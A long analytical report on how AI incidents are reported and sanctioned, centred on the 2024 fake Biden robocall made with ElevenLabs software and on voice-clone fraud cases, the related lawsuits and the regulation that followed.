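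Filings were especially likely to omit harm to third parties. They covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security faults, 58% of cases of fraud and manipulation, and 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that fraud often goes undisclosed because the victims bear the loss and the company rarely does. This fits the prediction that harming strangers does little damage to a company's reputation. But filings only show what companies tell investors, and a company may fix its product without mentioning the fix.

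Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. OpenAI appears in more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but the study excluded it because the company did not file with the commission. These companies' products reach enormous numbers of people and attract constant press coverage, so the companies would have many entries even if they fixed every fault after one incident. The totals therefore don't prove that large companies keep making the same mistakes.

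The counting rules make repetition even harder to measure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many as an unresolved question. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically groups news articles within a four-day window. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that later coverage can therefore turn one event into several entries. To find out whether a company had learned from an incident, researchers would need to know how often the same failure occurred before and after it, and how much people used the product in each period. Developers hold most of that information.

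### What happens after someone files a report

Other industries have run official reporting schemes for decades. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the schemes along seven dimensions:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability
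- who submits and who receives reports
- whether reports concern safety, rights or security
- whether they cover actual harm, near misses or hazards
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who can learn the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing the company or taking regulatory action

Few schemes serve both learning and accountability, because people hesitate to report their own mistakes to someone who can fine them. America's Aviation Safety Reporting System prioritises learning. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and revealed hazards that no other source had picked up. Its record is the best evidence that an industry can learn from failures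 without punishing the people who report them.

NASA runs a similar scheme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

Reports can also change behaviour when they go to someone with power. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Deterrence may explain the drop. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

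Those who receive reports of AI incidents often lack either the power or the expertise to act on them. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a private discussion among 36 experts at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025. Government AI safety institutes have much of the technical knowledge but no enforcement powers, and they need companies' voluntary cooperation to test new models. Regulators can impose penalties but often cannot interpret what developers tell them. According to the summary, reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them." The ideas it presents had notable support but not consensus, and it includes no measurements of its own.

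A serious incident may also fail to trigger a report. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. One of the three was an allegation that OpenAI did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded the case because the AI had not caused the attack, even though the developer may have had the most useful warning.

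Gomez and colleagues used these results to look for gaps in existing reporting laws, including those in the European Union and California. Most reporting triggers require confirmed harm, but a developer that sees someone misuse its model often cannot see what happens next. Under these laws, incidents are also assessed one at a time. Users of the Grok chatbot made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode, and assessing each image separately could miss the scale of the harm. Ten cases are too few to show how often reporting rules fail, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently.

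## The fake Biden robocall of January 2024

Incident databases rarely record what happens after the first news reports of a case, but officials and courts documented the fake Biden call in unusual detail, from the first email to the penalties that the man behind it refuses to pay. Within five weeks, investigators and reporters had identified everyone in the chain. Three companies that placed or carried the calls then had to change their procedures. No authority took action against ElevenLabs, whose software produced the voice.

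### From the script to the calls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, set out the evidence in *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024). Kramer was a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. On Friday, January 19, 2024, he asked Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to make roughly 25,000 calls that Sunday evening, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary.

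Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the recording with software on ElevenLabs' website and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The message urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November.

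Kramer also wanted recipients to see a local phone number, because people are more likely to answer one, and he found one through a campaign-finance filing. Fortune (2024) reported that it was the personal mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. She was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name, which was not on the ballot. The message told people to call her number if they wanted to stop getting calls. Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening, and strangers were already ringing Sullivan back. She reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

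### Tracing the caller and the voice

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because the caller ID was false, but telephone traceback does not need a genuine caller ID. The industry's traceback group found that Lingo Telecom had put some of the calls onto the network, and Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation. The trace took 17 days, ending with a subpoena response dated February 7 in which Life named Kramer as the client of Voice Broadcasting, a company with the same owners as Life.

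Pindrop analysed only the audio and published its result on January 25. According to Balasubramaniyan, the company removed silence and noise from the 39-second clip, reduced the audio to telephone quality and cut it into 155 quarter-second segments. Its software scored each segment from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (genuine). After the first two seconds, the scores stayed below 0.3, Pindrop's threshold for a real voice. Pindrop then compared the artefacts in the recording with those of 122 speech systems and found a 99% likelihood that the source was ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. ElevenLabs' own public classifier gave an 84% likelihood that the company's software had made the clip.

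Pindrop sells deepfake detection, so it had a commercial interest in announcing a match, and "similar components" could also have described another company's product. The magician settled the question on February 23, when he told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs. Three days later, Kramer admitted ordering the calls. The phone trail would have led to him even if nobody had recognised the software, but the audio match put ElevenLabs in the news within days of the calls.

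After that, the consequences varied widely:

| Party | Part in the calls | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script and ordered the calls | $6 million FCC fine (September 2024); acquittal on all 22 state charges (June 2025); $22,500 judgment and a nationwide injunction (November 2025). He said he would pay neither sum. |
| The magician | Made the recording | Gave evidence; the FCC did not fine him and the voters did not sue him |
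| Lingo Telecom | Put at least 3,978 calls onto the network | $1 million settlement and a compliance plan (August 2024) |
| Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting | Placed the calls | Consent judgment with new checks and no payment (May 2025) |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice software | No legal action; it suspended the account and introduced a "no-go voices" policy |

### The companies that handled the calls

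The case against Lingo had little to do with AI. American carriers rate calls to tell other carriers how much they know about the caller. The top rating, A, means that the carrier knows its customer and has established the customer's right to use the displayed number. According to *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), the FCC's settlement with Lingo, the company gave an A to 3,978 calls that displayed Sullivan's number. It had relied on a certification from Life, a customer for 16 years, that Life would identify its own clients and verify their numbers. In *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* (2024), Simington wrote that the matter touched on deepfakes but was fundamentally about oversight of the rating system.

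The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty and settled for $1 million and a compliance plan. Lingo told Fortune that it had no part in producing the calls and had followed all the rules. But it had a strong reason to cooperate, because in February 2024 the FCC had notified all American carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with illegal calls within 48 hours. A phone company cannot survive if other carriers will not connect its calls, so this threat probably frightened Lingo more than the fine did.

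In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, which works to increase participation in elections, joined three New Hampshire voters in suing Life and Voice Broadcasting, as well as Lingo, over the calls. The plaintiffs later dropped their claims against Lingo by agreement and settled with Life and Voice Broadcasting through the *Consent Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire.

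Under that judgment, clients must sign a statement for every caller ID they use, and software must check that the client who signed for a number is the one using it. An employee must listen to each recorded message before the calls go out. If the employee finds a spoofed number or an attempt to intimidate voters, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund and alert the authorities. The court can punish violations as contempt.

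These are the most concrete changes anyone made after the robocall. Kramer's recording would now have to get past someone trained to recognise election deception. The judgment does not require the companies to publish results, so outsiders cannot easily tell how carefully they do the checks. It also binds only two companies, so a consultant with the same plan could try a competitor.

### Why a jury acquitted Kramer

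New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to a year in jail. He admitted organising the calls, so prosecutors did not need forensic evidence to connect him to them. He argued that the state's laws did not cover what he had done.

Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, explains that the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the 2024 primary calendar at Biden's request, but the state voted early anyway. Kramer argued that this made the primary a meaningless straw poll, to which the voter-suppression law did not apply. On the impersonation charges, Kramer's lawyers pointed out that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared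 candidate in the primary.

Kramer also testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI in politics, and called the robocall his "one good deed this year". His behaviour at the time does not fit this account well. The morning after the calls, he sent the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and said nothing in public for weeks. The magician said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reports that Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden. Phillips's campaign denied any involvement, and Kramer said he had acted alone.

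The jury acquitted him on every count. Ramer inferred that the jurors had accepted the legal arguments, but the jury did not give reasons, and some jurors may have believed his account of his motives. Either way, better tracing would not have helped the prosecution, which already had the right man and his confession.

### Why the $6 million fine can go unpaid

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits sending false caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The fine did not depend on whether the primary counted. The offence was using Sullivan's number, so he could have committed it with a recording of his own voice.

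The FCC started from $1,000 a call, its usual figure in mass-spoofing cases, and doubled it because Kramer's conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful. Multiplied by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, this came to $6 million. The rules allowed up to $14,067 per violation, or about $42 million for those calls. Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's chair at the time, warned anyone planning similar calls that "we will find you and you will pay."

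Kramer did not contest the fine but told the Associated Press that he would not pay it. He can refuse because of how the law lets the government collect such fines, which the Supreme Court explained on June 4 in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). The phone companies AT&T and Verizon had challenged fines of about $57 million and $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. They argued that the FCC had violated their constitutional right to a jury trial by finding them liable itself.

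The Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one, but its reasoning makes the agency's fines look weak. It held that the companies had not lost their right to a jury, because an FCC order of this kind creates no obligation to pay. The FCC cannot seize the recipient's assets. Unpaid fines accrue no interest, and the agency cannot use an unpaid order against the recipient in its other proceedings, although it may reconsider the underlying facts. If the recipient does nothing, the government can collect only by suing and proving its case to a jury, which must give the FCC's findings no weight.

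The Justice Department decides whether to sue Kramer. It has five years from the date of the order, until the end of September 2029, to do so. News coverage up to early December 2026 had not mentioned such a suit.

The Justice Department does sometimes sue over fake caller IDs. It won a penalty of nearly $10 million and an injunction against a man named Rhodes, who had made thousands of spoofed calls across the country. The federal prosecutor for Montana said when announcing the result that the person responsible for such calls "usually escapes accountability". If the department sued Kramer, the defence that worked in New Hampshire would help him less, because false caller ID can be illegal whether or not an election counts. He could still argue that he did not intend to defraud or harm anyone.

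Simington dissented from the fine against Kramer and published no reasons with the order. He was probably following a position he had announced a few weeks earlier. In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, from imposing civil penalties without a jury. Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024) reported that Simington would vote against every FCC fine until the agency determined how the decision affected its own powers. Radio World's *Simington Dissents Are Due to Concern Over FCC’s Forfeitures* describes him doing so in cases about pirate radio and a ham radio operator who interfered with first responders.

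His vote was therefore probably not a defence of Kramer's conduct. *FCC v. AT&T* has since settled the constitutional question. The FCC can keep issuing these fines because nobody has to pay them until a jury agrees, so Kramer's expected sanction is well below $6 million.

### The voters' $22,500

The three voters who sued had each recognised the call as fake and voted anyway. They could still claim money without proving a financial loss because the laws they relied on set a fixed amount for each violation. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc calculated that each voter was due $500 under the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls, and $2,000 under two state election laws. She recommended tripling each voter's total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly.

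The Laconia Daily Sun reported that Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendation. The November 2025 order also bans Kramer from organising deceptive election robocalls anywhere in the United States.

The acquittal did not prevent the voters from winning their lawsuit, because they sued under different laws and faced the lower civil standard of proof. Saint-Marc treated the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence that Kramer had acted deliberately, so the FCC's case helped the voters even though he had not paid the fine. But Kramer never responded to the lawsuit, so the court could take the voters' factual allegations as true. Of the three proceedings, he contested only the criminal case, in which he was acquitted.

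Kramer said in late 2025 that he would not pay the voters their $22,500 either, according to Insurance Journal. This refusal is riskier than ignoring the FCC's $6 million fine, because a court judgment is a binding debt that earns interest, and the voters can ask the court to help them collect it. Their lawyers said they would consider further action if he did not pay.

The sum is small mainly because so few people sued. If all 9,581 calls had led to the same award, Kramer would owe about $72 million. But hardly anyone would pursue a federal case for 20 months to win $7,500. These voters had the support of the League, two law firms and an advocacy group.

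### Why nobody took ElevenLabs to court

The FCC identified ElevenLabs in its order as the source of the software but required nothing of the company. The voters sued four defendants, and ElevenLabs was not among them. The state prosecuted Kramer.

None of the laws used in these cases fits a company that, like ElevenLabs, only supplies a voice and does not choose the number, the recipients or the words. The Truth in Caller ID Act applies to whoever causes a false number to appear. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act applies to whoever initiates a call, directly or through an agent. New Hampshire's civil election laws cover people who deliver political messages without the required disclosures or misrepresent where a call comes from.

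There is also a reasonable case that the law should not have covered ElevenLabs. Kramer said that even the magician did not know how Kramer planned to use the recording, and the company knew less than the magician. However, a developer does not need to know a user's plans to recognise that someone is cloning the president's voice. It could block that voice for everyone and lose very little legitimate business.

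ElevenLabs suspended the account that had made the recording and introduced a "no-go voices" policy, which is meant to stop users from cloning the voices of candidates in certain major elections. The policy covers more than a repeat of this incident, but it is much narrower than the consent check Balasubramaniyan proposed, which would also protect people who are not famous.

This case counts against the economic theory, because ElevenLabs changed its product even though the victims were strangers and no authority was pursuing it. But it isn't a strong counterexample, because the change cost the company little. Few paying customers need a clone of a presidential candidate's voice, and a company selling cloned voices in an election year had good reason to worry about new legislation. ElevenLabs may also have been working on the block before the robocall. Publicity probably brought the safeguard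 sooner, but nothing here suggests that it could have produced an expensive one.

A written policy also does not show that the block works, so independent tests are needed. Even a perfect block at one company would leave other tools available, and Balasubramaniyan expected future attackers to use a different system.

### What being named did to ElevenLabs' business

ElevenLabs announced a valuation of $1.1 billion on January 22, 2024, the day after the calls and three days before Pindrop published its match. Investors had therefore agreed on that figure before anyone linked the company to the robocall, so it is a useful baseline. The valuation rose to $3.3 billion in January 2025 and $11 billion in February 2026. In September 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that a $300 million sale of employees' shares had valued the company at $22 billion, 20 times the January 2024 figure.

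Dina (2026), in *‘Let our people share in some of the value’*, reported that Goldman Sachs was among the buyers and that the company might list on a stock exchange within two and a half years. 乐天 (2026), in *语音AI公司ElevenLabs完成3亿美元员工股份回购 估值220亿美元*, reported that its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions and continuing contracts) rose from $350 million at the end of 2025 to more than $500 million within the next four months.

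A company that had suffered a large and lasting loss of trust would not have grown like this. But the figures cannot show that being named cost ElevenLabs nothing, because nobody knows what it would have been worth otherwise. If the publicity reduced its January 2025 valuation by 10%, the company would have been worth about $3.7 billion without the robocall, instead of $3.3 billion. Either way, an outsider would see from the published numbers that its value had tripled.

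Valuations are also a crude measure. They appear about once a year, so later growth would hide the loss of a customer who left in February 2024. The $22 billion figure is right only if the rest of the company was worth the same per share as the roughly 1.4% sold in September 2026. Some costs, such as extra spending on moderation, might show up only in the company's accounts. The publicity may even have brought in business by showing how convincing the voices were.

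The theory predicts a small loss anyway, because the people who got the calls were not ElevenLabs' customers. Businesses provide 55% of its revenue, and many use its software to run automated agents that talk to their own customers. To estimate the damage properly, researchers would need to compare ElevenLabs' sales and customer losses in early 2024 with those of similar voice companies that nobody had named as the source of the robocall.

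### The rules that followed

Kramer claimed credit for new regulation, saying in an interview that the rules would never have changed without him. On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC unanimously ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. Rosenworcel said this gave state attorneys general the right to pursue the people behind such calls.

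The ruling changed little for calls like Kramer's, which played a recording and so were already covered by the words "or prerecorded". It matters more for AI systems that hold a live conversation with whoever answers. It applies to people who make calls, and gives developers no new duty to check who is cloning whose voice. The FCC's reading of the law is also not final, because a defendant can challenge the agency's legal conclusions when the government sues to collect a fine, as the Supreme Court noted in *FCC v. AT&T*.

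New Hampshire passed its own law in 2024 requiring a disclosure when political advertising contains a deceptive deepfake. This closes part of the gap that Kramer's lawyers exploited, because a prosecutor or candidate can now cite a rule written for synthetic media. This law, too, is aimed at whoever distributes the message.

The federal proposals went further. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) describes draft FCC rules from August 2024 on AI-generated calls and texts. Rosenworcel said the FCC wanted callers to disclose an AI voice at the start of a call, and had separately proposed disclosures for television and radio political advertisements that used AI. But the agency was still developing its AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidential election in November. By late 2025, Insurance Journal reported, the agency had shown signs of loosening regulation, and Trump was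 considering pressuring states to stop regulating AI. Attorneys general from 36 states, including New Hampshire, wrote to Congress to oppose any federal attempt to override state laws on AI risks.

Officials have kept pressing phone companies. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) describes a request that 49 attorneys general sent to the FCC in November 2026. Carriers may accept calls only from providers listed in an FCC database, and the attorneys general want the agency to vet each provider before listing it. They also support proposals to suspend or remove providers that break the rules. These changes could make it harder to place more fake election calls, whichever company's software produced the voice.

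In the same announcement, Attorney General Kwame Raoul called robocalls "a continued nuisance to nearly every American". The complaint covers illegal calls of every kind and gives no count of those that imitate politicians, so it does not show whether calls like Kramer's returned during the 2026 campaign. If they did become rarer, it would be hard to attribute the decline to his punishment, because anyone considering a similar scheme could read that he had been acquitted and was refusing to pay.

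## Voice-clone fraud

Pindrop published a match between the robocall audio and ElevenLabs' software, and the man who made the recording confirmed it. Victims of ordinary voice-clone fraud seldom get such a match or confirmation. Police and prosecutors pursue the caller and the money, not the voice software. Actors who recognised their own voices, rather than fraud victims, brought the best-known lawsuits against voice companies.

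### How the fraud works

A typical scheme has five steps:

1. The fraudster finds a recording of the person they want to imitate, often in a video posted online. Some tools need only a few seconds of speech.
2. They upload the recording to a cloning service, or run cloning software on their own computer, and type what the voice should say.
3. They call the target with an urgent story and a reason to keep it secret. An accomplice may play a lawyer or a police officer.
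4. The target makes a bank transfer, sends cryptocurrency or hands cash to a courier.
5. Accomplices move the money through other accounts, often in several countries, to make it hard to follow.

Investigators usually begin with the payment, because banks keep records and can sometimes stop the transfer. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to block about $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Investigators can trace the money from the receiving account to whoever laundered it, and sometimes to the caller.

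Investigators have much less reason to identify the program that cloned a voice than the person who used it. To prove wire fraud, an American prosecutor must show that the defendant schemed to get money by deception and used electronic communications to do it, but not which program produced the voice. There is often no recording to examine anyway, since few people record their phone calls. A cloning company's logs could identify the customer, but investigators first need to know which company to ask.

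Police may sometimes identify the voice-cloning tool from a seized laptop or a card statement and leave it out of the public charges, so its absence there doesn't prove that nobody knows which tool was used. But if only the police know, the developer faces no public pressure, and a victim who wants to sue it doesn't know its name.

### What investigators traced in four cases

In March 2023 the Washington Post reported on a Canadian couple who got a call from a man claiming to be a lawyer. He said their son had killed an American diplomat in a car crash, then put on someone who sounded like the son. The couple sent C$21,000 through a Bitcoin terminal. The family reported the fraud to the police but did not get the money back. The son had posted snowmobiling videos on YouTube, which could have supplied a voice sample. The Post did not connect the call to any developer. The caller may not have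 used a clone, because a frightened parent can mistake a human impostor for their child.

Some calls never lead to an investigation. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a Senate subcommittee in June 2023 that a caller had demanded $1 million for the return of her daughter, whose sobbing voice she thought she recognised. Before paying anything, she learned that her daughter was safe. She said she contacted the police, who called it a prank and told her they could do nothing. Her testimony did not name the caller or any voice-cloning tool.

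Companies lose far more per call. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam until a video meeting with what turned out to be fakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The police thought the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage and added synthetic voices. When Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim, the police had announced no arrests, and neither Arup nor the police had named the software's developer.

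Investigators got much further with a scheme that federal prosecutors in Manhattan made public on November 5, 2026. Prosecutors charged three men with taking more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the indictment describes a caller who imitated a chief executive and asked an employee for help with a confidential deal. The caller then sent the employee to conspirators posing as lawyers at a large international firm, one of whom gave instructions for the transfer. The named losses include $4.8 million from a hospital system in Missouri and $11.6 million from a British financial technology company.

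The charges show how much investigators can learn without publicly identifying the voice software. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that prosecutors listed receiving accounts in nine countries, described how the money was converted into cryptocurrency, and described a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". They also quoted one defendant boasting that he had laundered more than $400 million in three years. In its announcement, the Justice Department did not name the tools or say whether anyone had recovered any money.

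Police in Spain and Britain arrested the three men between June and September 2026, and American extradition requests are pending. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) reports that each faces up to 104 years in prison. No court has tested the allegations. If prosecutors prove them, tracing and enforcement will have succeeded against the people who ran the fraud, without the developer's involvement.

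### What the loss figures count

No official figure measures the money lost to voice clones. The closest is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. For the first time, it gives a separate total for crimes involving AI: 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer-protection agency, tracks imposter scams, in which someone pretends to be a person or organisation the victim trusts. Reported losses to these scams were $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure (FTC, 2026).

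| Reported losses in 2025 | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime (FBI) | $20.9 billion | Every type of complaint, with or without AI |
| AI-related crime (FBI) | $893 million | Complaints that mention AI in any role |
| AI-related business email compromise (FBI) | $30.3 million | Fraudulent payment requests to businesses, by fake email or cloned voice |
| AI-related distress scams (FBI) | Over $5 million | Fake emergencies involving a relative or friend |
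| Imposter scams (FTC) | $3.5 billion | Impersonation of all kinds, with or without AI |

The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if the reported information refers to AI. The $893 million total therefore includes cases where people wrongly suspected a clone, and leaves out cases where the clone was so convincing that they never suspected one. About 71% of the total comes from investment scams, in which fraudsters often use chatbots to write messages, so most of it has little to do with copied voices.

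Many victims also tell nobody. Americans reported losing a record $15.9 billion to scams of every kind in 2025, and an FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* said reported losses are just a fraction of actual losses.

The Manhattan case suggests that the FBI's count for businesses is far too low. If the alleged $129 million was spread evenly over the 20 months of the scheme, about $77 million fell in 2025. That is more than twice the $30.3 million that the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise that year. The comparison is rough, because some victims were outside the United States and may have had no reason to complain to the FBI. But companies may also have reported a fraud without realising that the voice was synthetic, or not reported it at all to avoid embarrassment.

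### The celebrity clones of January 2023

In an early case, the developer's name became public within days. ElevenLabs had just released a public test version of its software when users of the message board 4chan began sharing clips of cloned celebrity voices. In one clip, the actress Emma Watson's cloned voice read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, reported on the misuse. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) describes the company's response.

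ElevenLabs acknowledged on Twitter that it was seeing increasing misuse, and said it could trace any clip back to the user who made it. It considered asking for payment details or full identification before cloning, or checking every cloning request by hand. By February 1 it had announced that free users could no longer create custom voices, that it would ban accounts reported for harmful content and that it would release a tool for detecting AI-generated audio.

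ElevenLabs changed its product to protect strangers after bad publicity, though no authority had ordered it to, as also happened after the robocall a year later. This is some evidence that exposure alone can change a company's behaviour. But the company chose about the cheapest option it had considered. Free users brought in no revenue, and some would start paying to clone voices. Checking each request by hand would have cost far more and slowed service for every customer. The people in the clips were also celebrities who could afford lawyers, so the company may have feared a lawsuit.

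The change made misuse easier to trace but did little to prevent it. Someone with a payment card could still upload another person's voice. The magician who made the fake Biden recording in January 2024 told NBC News it cost him $1.

### Actors who recognised their own voices

An actor whose voice appears in a product can identify the developer without forensic analysis, because the company sells the product under its own name. Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, were paid $1,200 and $400 respectively to record samples for anonymous clients on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. The clients assured them that the recordings were for research or internal tests. Lehrman later heard what sounded like his voice on a podcast about AI. In May 2024 the two sued Lovo, a California company, for selling copies of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

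In July 2025 a federal judge in New York, Paul Oetken, dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright in a recording does not stop someone from making a new one that imitates the voice. Oetken let the actors continue with claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices, and with claims under New York's civil rights law, which restricts the commercial use of a person's voice without written consent. A narrow copyright claim over Lovo's use of Sage's actual recordings also survived. The ruling didn't decide whether Lovo was liable, but it showed that some state laws let people take a developer to court over the use of their voices.

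Two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, sued ElevenLabs in August 2024, together with authors and publishers whose audiobooks they had recorded. The narrators said the company had used those recordings to make two of its standard voices, Bella and Adam. The parties settled, so no court decided whether ElevenLabs had done anything wrong.

Both suits concern voices that the company itself offered for sale, and neither asked a court to decide whether a developer is liable when a customer uploads a stranger's voice and uses the clone to steal. A complete win for the actors would have given voice companies a reason to license the voices they sell, but not necessarily to check what their customers upload.

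A famous person can sometimes get a company to change its behaviour without suing. In 2024 OpenAI announced that it would stop using one of ChatGPT's voices after the actress Scarlett Johansson said it sounded "eerily similar" to hers. The parents of the Canadian snowmobiler could not have put comparable pressure on a company, even if they had known which one to approach.

### Laws that protect a voice

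On September 30, 2026, the Tokyo District Court recognised a person's right to their own voice for the first time in Japan, as Yamaguchi reports in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*. Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime actor known for his deep voice, objected to a TikTok account that used an apparent clone of it to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends. The defence argued that the voice only resembled Tsuda's and had not harmed his reputation. Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi held that using a voice without permission infringes the owner's publicity rights when the obvious aim is to exploit the voice's commercial appeal. The court rejected Tsuda's demand to have the videos deleted because the account had already closed.

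The dispute was over the account that used the voice, and Yamaguchi mentions no claim against the maker of the cloning software. The court's reasoning would also be hard to apply to most fraud, since a grandson's voice has no commercial appeal to exploit. PPC Land mentions a Berlin ruling from August 2025 that also found unauthorised voice cloning unlawful. The defendant in that case was a YouTuber who had used the voice, not the maker of the tool.

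Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, goes further by protecting everyone's voice, including simulations of it. It also allows claims against companies that distribute cloning tools, but only if a tool's primary purpose or function is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. A site that sells only clones of pop stars might meet that test, but a company that mainly sells narration and dubbing can reply that unauthorised cloning is a misuse of its product rather than the product's purpose.

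The NO FAKES Act, a US federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It would also apply to toolmakers, but only those whose product is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, so it would largely exclude general cloning services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposes the bill because it expects the takedown rules for websites to lead to the removal of lawful speech such as parody.

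These laws are also poorly suited to deterring fraud because they give the claim to the person whose voice was cloned rather than the person who lost the money. A scammer might clone a son's voice to fake an emergency and take his parents' money, or clone a chief executive's voice to defraud the company. The son or the executive may be able to sue over the imitation, but the parents or the company would usually need a different legal claim to recover their loss from the developer. Whoever sued would still have to show which developer's tool made the clone.

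### The FTC's attempt to reach suppliers

The FTC, the American agency best placed to act against voice-cloning companies, considered a rule about suppliers but set it aside. Its Impersonation Rule, which took effect in April 2024, prohibits people from posing as a government or business. The rule covers fraudsters who pretend to be a company's chief executive, but not those who pretend to be someone's grandchild.

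An early draft would also have prohibited supplying the "means and instrumentalities" for such impersonation. In the final rule, the FTC recorded commenters' complaints that the draft did not explain when the agency would use this power. Some wanted the ban to apply only to suppliers who knew they were aiding impersonation. Without that condition, they argued, the rule risked imposing strict liability (liability without fault) on "innocent and unwitting" suppliers, in the words of the FTC's summary quoted by Legal Dive.

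The agency dropped the provision from the final rule and published a narrower proposal the same day. Under that proposal, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), a supplier would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that someone would use its product for prohibited impersonation. The proposal would also have banned the impersonation of individuals, which would cover romance and grandparent scams, according to *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

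In December 2024 the FTC announced that it would not proceed with the supplier provision "at this time". It went ahead with a hearing on the other part, the ban on impersonating individuals.

The narrower provision could have mattered a great deal for a company that ignored complaints about a particular account. Its effect is less clear for a company that knew only that some of its many customers were probably criminals. If "reason to know" had covered that general knowledge, the FTC could have pressed every cloning service to add checks. But if the phrase had required a warning about a specific customer, a company could have lowered its risk by not looking closely at its customers.

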